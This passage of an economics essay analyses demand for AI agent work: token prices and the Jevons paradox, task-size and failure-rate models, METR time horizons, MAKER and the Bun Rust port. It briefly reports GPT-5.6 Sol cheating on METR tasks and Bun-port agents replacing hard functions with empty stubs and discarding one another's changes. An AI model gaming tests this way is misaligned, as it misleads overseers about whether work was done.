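About two thirds of the extra hours come in retirement, when poor health may make them less enjoyable. If an hour in retirement counts as half an hour, the 2011 total falls slightly below the forecast. Crafts replies that people aged 65 and 70 report higher life satisfaction than people of any age between 20 and 65. His figures cover only men, and they count housework and childcare together with leisure.

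A bigger difficulty is that longer life accounts for about three quarters of the extra retirement. A man who lives ten years longer gains leisure even if he wants just as many goods as before. The last column of the table is therefore a better test of satiation. Paid work over a lifetime fell by 31 per cent even though lives became longer, so men took part of their new wealth as leisure. But they still did almost 80 per cent more paid work than the extended forecast implies. Crafts suggests that long retirements are partly responsible, because people have to save for them while they work.

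Keynes was partly right that people would come to prefer free time to more goods. This preference limits how much people will work, but they may want far more work done if someone else does it. A pensioner who would not spend another hour cleaning to have a tidier house may still want the tidier house if a machine does the cleaning.

### When enough depends on a rival

Relative wants are hardest to satisfy in a contest, where one side's gain is another's loss. Frank gives the example of parents bidding for houses near good schools. However much they spend, half of all children must attend schools in the bottom half. He compares this to an arms race, in which each country's weapons lose value when its rival buys more.

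A lawsuit can work in the same way. Suppose two companies are fighting over £1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. If one pays for x hours and the other for y, at £c an hour, the first can expect to gain

1,000,000 × x ÷ (x + y) − c × x.

When each company responds as well as it can to the other, both buy 1,000,000 ÷ (4c) hours, where c is the price per hour. At £100 an hour, each buys 2,500 hours. At £10 an hour, each buys 25,000 hours, but still spends £250,000 and still has an even chance of winning.

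At the old price, 2,500 hours of AI work were enough to give a company a one in two chance of winning against its rival. If the price falls and the rival increases to 25,000 hours while the company stays at 2,500, the company's chance drops to one in eleven. In this model, the price elasticity of demand is 1 at every price, so demand never saturates, unlike demand for cloth.

Real disputes have limits that the model leaves out. The facts may be so clear that more research changes nothing, or a judge may restrict the length of filings. Advertising is also only partly a contest, because a campaign can attract new customers as well as a rival's. But wherever success depends on doing better than someone else, cheaper work for both sides can raise the amount each side needs. The number of lawsuits in the example is fixed, so all the growth in W = N × s comes from s, the size of each job. Cheaper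 legal work might also lead companies to bring claims they would once have dropped, which would raise N.

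## What has happened to demand as AI work became cheaper

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, which may be a whole word or part of one. They charge one price per million tokens for the text a customer sends and a higher price for the text the model writes. Some models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. The cost of a job therefore depends on both the price per token and how many tokens the job uses.

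Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports figures from an index by the data company Silicon Data. By June 2026, the price of a token had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023, but spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this the "Jevons paradox in action", because companies run more agents and automate more work as tokens get cheaper.

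Nobody can work out a price elasticity from those two numbers, because the price fall goes back to 2023 and the spending figure covers only about six months. If the price fell by 20 per cent in those six months while spending doubled, customers bought 2.5 times as many tokens, an elasticity of about 4. If the whole tenfold fall came in that period, they bought 20 times as many, and the elasticity was 1.3. If the price did not change, the doubling would not show how buyers respond to price.

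Analysts at the consultancy Bain, whom Rogelberg also cites, report that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens used grew by 450 per cent, to 5.5 times the earlier amount. Spending therefore rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. If the lower price were the only cause of the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.5, far above the threshold for the Jevons paradox.

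But several other changes would have raised use even at the old price. New customers arrived, agents used more tokens for each request, and better models could do work that earlier ones could not do at any price. If these changes alone would have raised use 2.75-fold, the elasticity was exactly 1, and if they would have tripled it, about 0.9. Some companies also encouraged their staff to use as much AI as possible, which people in the industry call "tokenmaxxing". Uber spent its AI budget for 2026 in four months and then, according to Bloomberg, limited each employee to $1,500 a month. An employee who always reaches that limit has an elasticity of exactly 1, since their spending stays the same however cheap tokens become.

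### Isolating the effect of price

Comparing sellers who offer the same model at different prices is one way to separate the effect of price from these other causes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to hundreds of models. Anyone with enough hardware can run the models that are published for download, so more than twenty companies may sell access to the same one. If one company changes its price and the others don't, the model's quality can't explain a change in that company's sales.

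Demirer and colleagues compared such day-to-day price differences with the number of tokens each company sold. Their preferred estimates of the elasticity were just above 1, so a company that cut its price by 1 per cent sold slightly over 1 per cent more tokens. Some of those extra sales came from rivals, and OpenRouter can automatically send requests to the cheapest seller. If every seller cut its price at once, none would win customers from the others, and total use would rise by less. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold for the whole market in the short run.

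Demirer and colleagues call these estimates preliminary. They could not fully rule out that demand also affects prices. For example, a seller might raise its price when its machines are busy, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The estimate also probably reflects downloadable models more than closed ones, because closed models' prices rarely change, yet downloadable models account for less than 30 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology firms, and nearly half of their recent use was for programming.

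The estimate also covers only what customers do within days of a price change. A developer can send more requests on the day a price falls, but designing a new product takes much longer. In Fouquet and Pearson's history of lighting, demand responded most strongly when cheap light made new activities possible, and that took decades.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds a much weaker relationship between price and use. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which would be an elasticity of about 0.06. But this compares different models, and expensive models are often better. Customers may pay more for better work, so the figure probably understates how much more they would use the same model if its price fell.

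Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model mostly took work from older Sonnets. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also attracted a lot of use, but use of other models didn't immediately drop. Some of that work may have been new, though customers could also have moved it from services outside OpenRouter.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

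How far prices have fallen depends on what a customer buys. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Similarly, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but prices for the most advanced models showed almost no steady trend, because models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

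In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared several ways of measuring the change. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with models' scores on standard tests, then used a regression to estimate the price of a fixed level of capability in each month.

| What the measure follows, January 2025 to July 2026 | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price per token of each model already on sale | −7% |
| Average price per token of the models on sale | +7% |
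| Price per token at a fixed level of capability | −40% (95% interval: −10% to −59%) |

Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so a buyer who kept the same one saved little. The whole fall in price for a given level of capability came from better models that cost about as much as the ones they replaced. The size of that fall is uncertain, with Zhu's estimates ranging from 29 to 59 per cent a year depending on how the calculation treated errors in the scores and whether it included six tests that may have been in some models' training data.

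Prices also fell in steps, as new models appeared, and Zhu found no overall fall between January and July 2026. Yet those months make up most of the period in which spending doubled, according to Silicon Data's index. Zhu used list prices and did not weight them by sales, so customers may have paid less because of discounts. Unless they did, falling prices could explain the doubling only if customers were responding late to the 2025 cuts. New customers and more capable agents seem at least as likely a cause.

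Customers usually want a completed task and have no use for the tokens themselves. The price that should affect how many tasks they order is

price per task = price per token × tokens per task.

If tokens become 90 per cent cheaper but an agent uses ten times as many, the task costs the same. Customers then have no new reason to order more tasks, even though token use has risen tenfold.

Zhu could not establish whether the price per task at a fixed level of capability had risen or fallen. Three versions of the calculation, covering different months, gave annual changes of +36, +120 and −38 per cent, and all three margins of error included zero. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had only once counted the tokens each model needed, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month, so the calculation could not show whether a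 model had come to need fewer tokens. Zhu also withdrew a result on the price per task from an earlier version of the paper.

Emberson and Roodman, of the research group Epoch AI, are more confident. According to Zhu, they estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Their estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on that path, too few to test the estimate. Many customers don't choose the cheapest option. In Demirer and colleagues' data, downloadable models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet most tokens went to closed models. The price a typical customer pays for a task may therefore have fallen much less than thirteenfold a year.

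The number of tokens per task is also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents cost far more than ordinary chats because they repeatedly send accumulated material back to the model. Token use varied widely between problems and between attempts, and attempts that used more tokens were not more successful. Growth in token use is therefore a poor measure of growth in completed work.

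### Zhang and Zhang's structural Jevons paradox

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that cheaper tokens can cause agents to use more of them. When the price falls, a company that builds agents can afford to let them reason longer, keep more material in memory and use more tools, so it may buy more tokens without selling more services. Zhang and Zhang call this a structural Jevons paradox because it comes from changes in how companies build their agents.

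Total token use is the number of tasks times the tokens used per task, so percentage increases in the two roughly add together. Suppose that when tokens become 1 per cent cheaper, customers order 0.6 per cent more tasks and developers use 0.6 per cent more tokens on each. Token use then rises by about 1.2 per cent and total spending rises too, although either increase alone would have left spending lower.

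Zhang and Zhang's evidence for this is a mathematical model. They assume that developers choose the most profitable design and that more complex designs use more tokens. From this they derive, under conditions they describe as general, that total demand for computing rises faster than its price falls. They also assume that customers value an AI model by how it compares with its rivals, and conclude that a company must keep improving its model to stop it from losing value. Their computer simulation reproduces these results, but they say it contains no mechanisms beyond those in the equations, so it does not test whether real companies behave this way.

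The Bain analysts' remark that tokens per query have risen fits the model, but agents would also use more tokens if people gave them harder tasks. That differs from an agent using ten times as many tokens on the same task, which does not increase W, the total amount of AI work.

### More software, but no more use of it

Even when AI helps people finish more work, there may be no demand for the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use. They matched each programmer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

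They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, along with agents that work beside the programmer and agents that work independently. These were the changes about five to seven months after adoption:

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete alone | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +180% |
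| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +30% |

The final figure includes nothing for independent agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. Among the agents that work beside a programmer, only Claude Code showed a clear increase in releases (29 per cent).

People might adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make it look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other, Docker, was associated with a 23 per cent rise. Agents that work beside the programmer raised commits by 109 per cent, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of their effect.

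The gains shrink because each stage also needs human effort, such as reviewing and testing code. The paper describes this with a formula. If one stage produces A times as much as before and people put no more effort into the next, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

With autocomplete, programmers changed 228 per cent more lines, so A is 3.28 at the first stage. The formula gives 54 per cent more files, and applying it to the remaining stages gives 9 per cent more releases. Both are close to the measured figures, although Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's parameters to fit the same data. Under the formula, even unlimited code would increase the number of files by at most 59 per cent.

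They also found that Apple's app store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, and Google's store for Android phones recovered from about 42,000 new apps a month to 60,000. But the total number of ratings or downloads that new apps and extensions received in their first three months did not increase in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

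One possible reason is delay. The data end in early 2026, only about a year after GitHub introduced the first widely used coding agent. People need time to discover new apps, and developers need time to improve them in response to complaints.

The market may also be close to saturated. People have limited free time for apps, so a new one may mostly take users from an old one, which would put developers in a contest much like the lawsuit in the previous section. If delay is the explanation, total use should eventually rise as the new apps find users, but in a saturated market it would stay roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues cannot yet tell which explanation is right, and they suggest that many of the extra apps may also be worse. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, so they would miss any demand that AI is meeting there.

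Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, find that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 and that average quality declined. Readers still gained from the larger selection because many niche titles each found a small audience. On a stock-image marketplace, Goldberg and Lam found that a large increase in supply pushed out established sellers, so some of the new images replaced pictures that customers would otherwise have bought.

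## More tasks or larger tasks

Total AI work is the number of tasks times their average size (W = N × s), so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of N and s. Economists call growth in N extensive and growth in s intensive.

What customers want affects the size of the jobs they order, especially in contests such as lawsuits. But a law firm that needs 25,000 hours of research can split the work into pieces instead of giving it all to one agent. The best size for a piece depends on how often agents fail and how much effort it takes to hand work over and check it.

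### A model of task size

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a manager splits a long job into pieces that would each take a skilled person s hours, and gives each piece to an agent. Each attempt costs s for the agent's work, plus a fixed k for explaining the piece and checking the result. One unit of cost is the price of agent work that would take a skilled person one hour, so k = 5 means that explaining and checking a piece costs as much as five such hours of work.

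The agent fails at a constant rate r per hour, so it finishes a piece with probability e^(−rs), where e is about 2.718. If the check finds a failure, the agent starts that piece again. On average it needs e^(rs) attempts, so each hour of finished work costs

C = (s + k) ÷ s × e^(rs).

Larger pieces spread k over more work, which lowers the first part of the formula. But an agent is more likely to fail on a larger piece, and each failure wastes more work, so the second part rises. The cost is lowest when

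1 ÷ (s + k) − 1 ÷ s + r = 0,

which gives

s = (−k + √(k² + 4k/r)) ÷ 2.

For an agent that succeeds half the time on four-hour pieces, r is 0.693 ÷ 4, or about 0.17.

| Length at which the agent succeeds half the time | Cost of handover and check (k) | Best size of piece | Cost per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 1.1 hours | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 3.4 hours | 4.5 |
| 16 hours | 0.25 | 2.3 hours | 1.2 |
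| 16 hours | 5 | 8.5 hours | 2.3 |

The best piece size is larger for agents that are more reliable or whose work takes more effort to check. When checking takes little effort, the best size is roughly √(k/r), so an agent that can handle jobs four times as long should get pieces about twice as long. The best size never exceeds 1/r, however much effort checking takes. This limit is 5.8 hours for the first agent and 23 hours for the second.

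Demand doesn't appear in the formula, so a customer who wants ten times as much of the same work gets ten times as many pieces of the same size. The price of AI work does affect their size if people do the checking. Suppose a reviewer charges £50 per piece and an hour's worth of agent work costs £10, so k is 5. If agent work falls to £1 and the reviewer's fee doesn't change, k rises to 50, and the best piece for the first agent grows from 3.4 to 5.2 hours. Cheaper agents can therefore lead to larger tasks, because human attention becomes relatively more expensive, while automatic checks push towards smaller ones.

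Long jobs soon become unaffordable if they aren't split into pieces. The first agent would finish a 40-hour job in one go about once in 1,024 attempts. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses similar arithmetic to argue that agents' costs rise exponentially with the length of a task, while human costs rise only in proportion to it. It concludes that making agents cheaper can do little to change the task length at which people become the better choice. But the exponential rise depends on nobody checking the work until the end. With k = 0.25 and pieces of 1.1 hours, the same 40-hour job costs about as much as 59 hours of agent work.

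### How large a task can agents finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get larger. It pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against the human time. The agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

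METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In the task-size model, such work has a high k because a new agent would need the whole history.

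Horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, according to a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the measure. If checking takes little effort, a sixfold increase makes the best size for a piece of work about 2.4 times as large. If total AI work had grown tenfold over the same period, the number of pieces would then have grown about fourfold.

The best agents have since outgrown METR's tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tried to cheat on some of the tasks:

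| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. With k = 0.25, the model's recommended piece size would be about 1.9 hours for a horizon of 11.3 hours and almost 10 hours for a horizon of 270 hours, so the direction of the trend is clearer than the size of task that suits a current agent.

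Many customers need work to succeed far more than half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about three or four hours. The estimates depend heavily on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80 per cent horizons by about a factor of ten.

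METR's tasks are also unusually easy to check, since a program can score them. METR's researchers found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Both the failure rate and the cost of checking may therefore be higher for most office work than these tests suggest, and the two have opposite effects on the best task size.

### Is the failure rate constant?

The model's constant failure rate comes from Toby Ord, who noticed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's data roughly fit a curve like the one for radioactive decay. An agent's 50 per cent horizon would then be its half-life. If it has an even chance of completing Monday's work, it has a one in four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step ruins the whole task, and that agents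 rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

A constant failure rate implies that an agent's 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded at about 50 per cent of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would put their success rate at less than 1 per cent for 12-hour tasks (Ord's figure of 6.25 per cent appears to be a slip). Their measured success rate at 12 hours was more than 20 per cent. People may have been better than the agents at correcting their mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker workers could produce the same curve.

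Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success on a task of s hours is

exp(−(s/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, compared with about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up his assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But Hamilton's curve fitted the data no better overall than METR's, and its horizon for 99 per cent reliability is only a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

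Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, with a constant failure rate within each task. In the first hour, agents fail on 27 per cent of tasks. By the sixteenth hour, they have already failed on almost all the tasks with the shorter half-life, and they fail on only about 4 per cent of those that remain. The average failure rate falls steeply, although the rate within each task never changes. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

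Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao looks for evidence in repeated runs instead. If every task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a four-hour task should be exactly as likely as succeeding once at an eight-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others. If two successes at four hours are more common, the failure rate rises with length.

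In METR's older data, Zhao finds signs of a rising rate for all five of the most capable models. The same test finds them for three of five models in the newer data. A similar test, using only tasks that people had timed, finds them for none of ten. The tests assume that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. A rising rate could also mean only that difficulty increases faster than the time people need. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, code and drafting, and Zhao reports checking their work. The evidence is too weak to establish a rising rate, but it undermines confidence in a falling one.

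The task-size model can use any of these curves. For an agent that succeeds half the time at four hours, the results are:

| Failure rate within a piece | Success on a one-hour piece | Best size, k = 0.25 | Best size, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (κ = 0.6) | 74% | 1.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 84% | 1.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Rises (κ = 1.5) | 92% | 1.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The dispute barely affects the best task size when checking takes few resources, but it matters more when checking takes many, because an agent whose failure rate falls should then keep working for longer.

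*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, goes further and argues that if the failure rate falls as an agent works, dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial rate. This is right if nobody checks the pieces separately. With κ = 0.6, the agent in the table has a 20 per cent chance of finishing a 16-hour job alone, but four agents doing four hours each have only a 6 per cent chance of all succeeding. But if a manager checks every piece and has only the failed ones redone, the job takes on average 32 hours of agent work and eight checks, compared with 79 hours and about five checks for one agent that restarts the whole job after each failure. Dividing the job is then cheaper unless each check costs more than about 15 hours of agent work.

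A more serious problem for the model is that a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. A manager has to divide such a task differently or give it to a person or a better model. Smaller pieces still help because they separate the part the agent cannot do from the parts it can.

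### MAKER and a million one-step tasks

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab divided a task about as far as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading models managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

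The MAKER system assigned each agent a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answered the same question independently, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, completed the puzzle without error.

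Voting works because it makes rare mistakes much rarer. If an agent chooses the right move with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right move gets v votes ahead first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v).

If agents make one mistake in a thousand moves, roughly the rate for short answers in the experiment, they would make over a thousand mistakes in the whole puzzle without voting. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, they have about a 35 per cent chance of making no mistakes, and with a lead of three the chance is about 99.9 per cent. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is why discarding suspicious answers helped, though one move still needed 18 rounds of votes.

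Meyerson and colleagues also calculated the cost of larger pieces. When an agent makes m moves at a time, its vote is correct only if the whole sequence is right, and the cost per move rises by a factor of about 1 ÷ p^(m − 1). With one mistake per thousand moves, pieces of 1,000 moves cost nearly three times as much per move as single moves, and pieces of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much. This is the same exponential penalty as e^(rs) in the task-size model. Their formula includes no fixed cost for each handover, so the smallest piece is always the cheapest, as in the task-size model with k = 0.

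The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Agents need to pass on only a short description of where the disks are. Each position has one correct next move, so the system can count identical answers. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle in moments, as the researchers acknowledge. MAKER shows that agents with tiny tasks can carry out a very long plan, but the researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what a step was. They describe finding the best way to divide a task as an open question.

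### The Bun port

Bun, a commercial software project, is a less artificial case. Developers use it to run and test code in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes with memory were causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did it in 11 days that May. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he used, owns Bun and employs him.

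Sumner began by talking with Claude for three hours about how to translate each pattern in the old code. Claude turned the conversation into a written guide, and other agents worked out when each item in memory should be released. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, each a program that repeatedly gave agents one kind of work, such as translating files, correcting errors or getting failed tests to pass. At one point, 64 copies of Claude were working simultaneously. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and one applied the corrections.

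The first full translation didn't work. Sumner counted about 16,000 errors from the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives 1,600). The agents divided up the errors and corrected them, then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, and by 14 May the new version passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. In July, Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in the published Claude Code program and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

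Under the task-size model, the project's conditions favored small pieces. The written guide took a lot of work, but Sumner only had to do it once, and it made every later handover easier. The compiler and the tests checked results with little effort. Willison calls the tests crucial because they were written in a language that worked equally well with the old and new versions. Reviewing took more effort, since each piece had two reviewers, but that effort probably grew with the amount of code in the piece. In the model, only effort that is the same for every piece, regardless of size, is a reason to make pieces larger.

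The automatic checks also had gaps. Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, and some of them replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. Even rare failures of this kind can matter when a job has many pieces. Suppose a manager cuts a 100-hour job into pieces of 1.1 hours, and agents fail 17 per cent of their attempts. If the checks miss one failure in twenty, about one faulty piece will get through on average. If a single fault ruins the whole job, the job will succeed only about 40 per cent of the time.

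### Did Sumner give the agents one task or many?

The answer depends on what counts as a task. If Sumner's small team had four people who each worked 2,000 hours a year, the port replaced 8,000 hours of skilled work. The same total then fits several descriptions:

| What counts as one task | Number of tasks (N) | Average size (s) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole port | 1 | 8,000 hours |
| A workflow | About 50 | 160 hours |
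| A file, with its share of later repairs | 1,448 | 5.5 hours |

Counting customer orders would give one enormous task, while counting assignments to individual agents would give well over a thousand small ones. Figures for N and s therefore mean little unless whoever collects them says which they counted. Orders can get larger while assignments stay the same size.

For safety, it matters more who decided what the agents should do next. Most of the agents had bounded tasks, such as translating one file or correcting the errors in another. Sumner chose the sequence of stages, read the results for most of the 11 days, and stepped in when something went wrong. For example, when agents ran commands that hid or discarded one another's changes, he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid this. A person controlled the broad objective and most decisions about how to meet it, though Claude wrote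 and edited many of the workflows at Sumner's request.

A more capable agent could take over Sumner's part as an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. If it were told to rewrite Bun and chose the stages itself, it would have weeks of work and wide discretion over how to do it, while the other agents could do the same small tasks as before. The port would still have an end, because the tests either pass or fail. If the orchestrator were instead told to keep improving Bun for as long as anyone could find improvements, it would be an ambitious agent, even if no agent under it ever worked on more than one file.

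## What limits the division of work among many agents

At one point in the Bun port, 64 copies of Claude were working on a single job. Each of Salesforce's support conversations, by contrast, was a separate job, and an agent helping one customer didn't need to know what another had asked. If an organisation runs J jobs at once with n agents on each, the number of agents at work is

J × n.

Coordination limits n, the number of agents on each job, because agents that share a job have to divide it, pass on results and join the parts. Unrelated jobs need no such coordination, so J, the number of jobs, depends on how many jobs people want done and how many results they have time to check. Computing power limits the total number of agents, n × J, since every agent needs some. An organisation with enough computing power for 100 agents could put ten on each of ten jobs or one on each of 100.

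### From Smith to Becker and Murphy

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour. He gave the example of a nailer who could make 300,000 nails a year. In the remote Scottish Highlands, the nailer could not sell even 1,000 a year, which was one day's work, so he could not live by making nails alone.

George Stigler extended the argument to firms in 1951. In a small industry, each firm has to make its own parts and tools, because the industry doesn't buy enough of them to support a separate supplier. As the industry grows, specialist firms take over this work. If market size were the only limit, growing demand for AI work would lead people to divide each job among an increasing number of specialised agents.

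Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that market size often doesn't limit the division of labour. Most paediatricians in a city don't specialise in one childhood disease, though a large city presumably has enough sick children to keep such specialists busy. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would have to coordinate the child's care.

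In Becker and Murphy's model, a team must complete every task that goes into a product, and each of its n workers takes an equal share of the tasks. Workers with fewer tasks can spend more time learning each one, so output per worker rises with n. Coordination costs rise too. People have more reason to shirk when their share of the result is smaller, any specialist can hold up the others to get a better deal, and misleading messages are more likely to cause a breakdown. Net output per worker is

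y = B(n) − C(n),

where B is output per worker before coordination costs and C is the coordination cost per worker. A team should grow until one more member would add as much to C as to B. If B is still rising faster than C when everyone in the market has joined, market size is the limit, as Smith thought.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10√n and C is 0.5n. Net output per worker is then highest with a team of 100, where 5/√n = 0.5.

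| Coordination cost per worker | People in the market | Best team size | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5n | Thousands | 100 | 50 |
| 0.25n | Thousands | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5n | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| 0.25n | 40 | 40 | 53 |

Halving the coordination cost makes the best team four times as large. In a market of 40 people, halving the cost raises output but cannot enlarge the team. When coordination cost is the limit, higher demand doesn't enlarge the team. If ten times as many people want the product, ten teams of 100 should make it, so the number of teams (J) rises and the team size (n) stays the same.

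Knowledge can also make teams larger. If workers knew enough to double B at every team size, the best team in the first row would grow from 100 to 400. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent in the United States when they wrote. Larger cities and richer patients could also explain some of the increase. They support the model mostly with examples like this one, which are better evidence that coordination costs matter than of how large those costs are.

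### Why copies of a model have less need to specialise

Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical. Specialists become more productive because an hour spent learning a task is worth more to someone who does that task all day. Copies of a language model also start out identical, but they don't each have to learn, because a developer trains the model once and every copy has the result. A copy that handles only contracts is no better at them than one that also handles tax, unless someone gives it extra training or information. If learning were the only reason to divide work, B would not rise with n, and the best team would be a single agent.

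People avoid some coordination by training in two professions. Becker and Murphy point to economists who also take law degrees and so need less coordination with lawyers. Fewer health economists take medical degrees, because these cost much more. One round of training a general-purpose model covers law, economics and medicine.

There are other reasons to divide work. Several agents may finish a job sooner than one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a job with more material than that has to be split somehow. A second copy of the model that has not seen the first one's reasoning may notice mistakes the first one missed.

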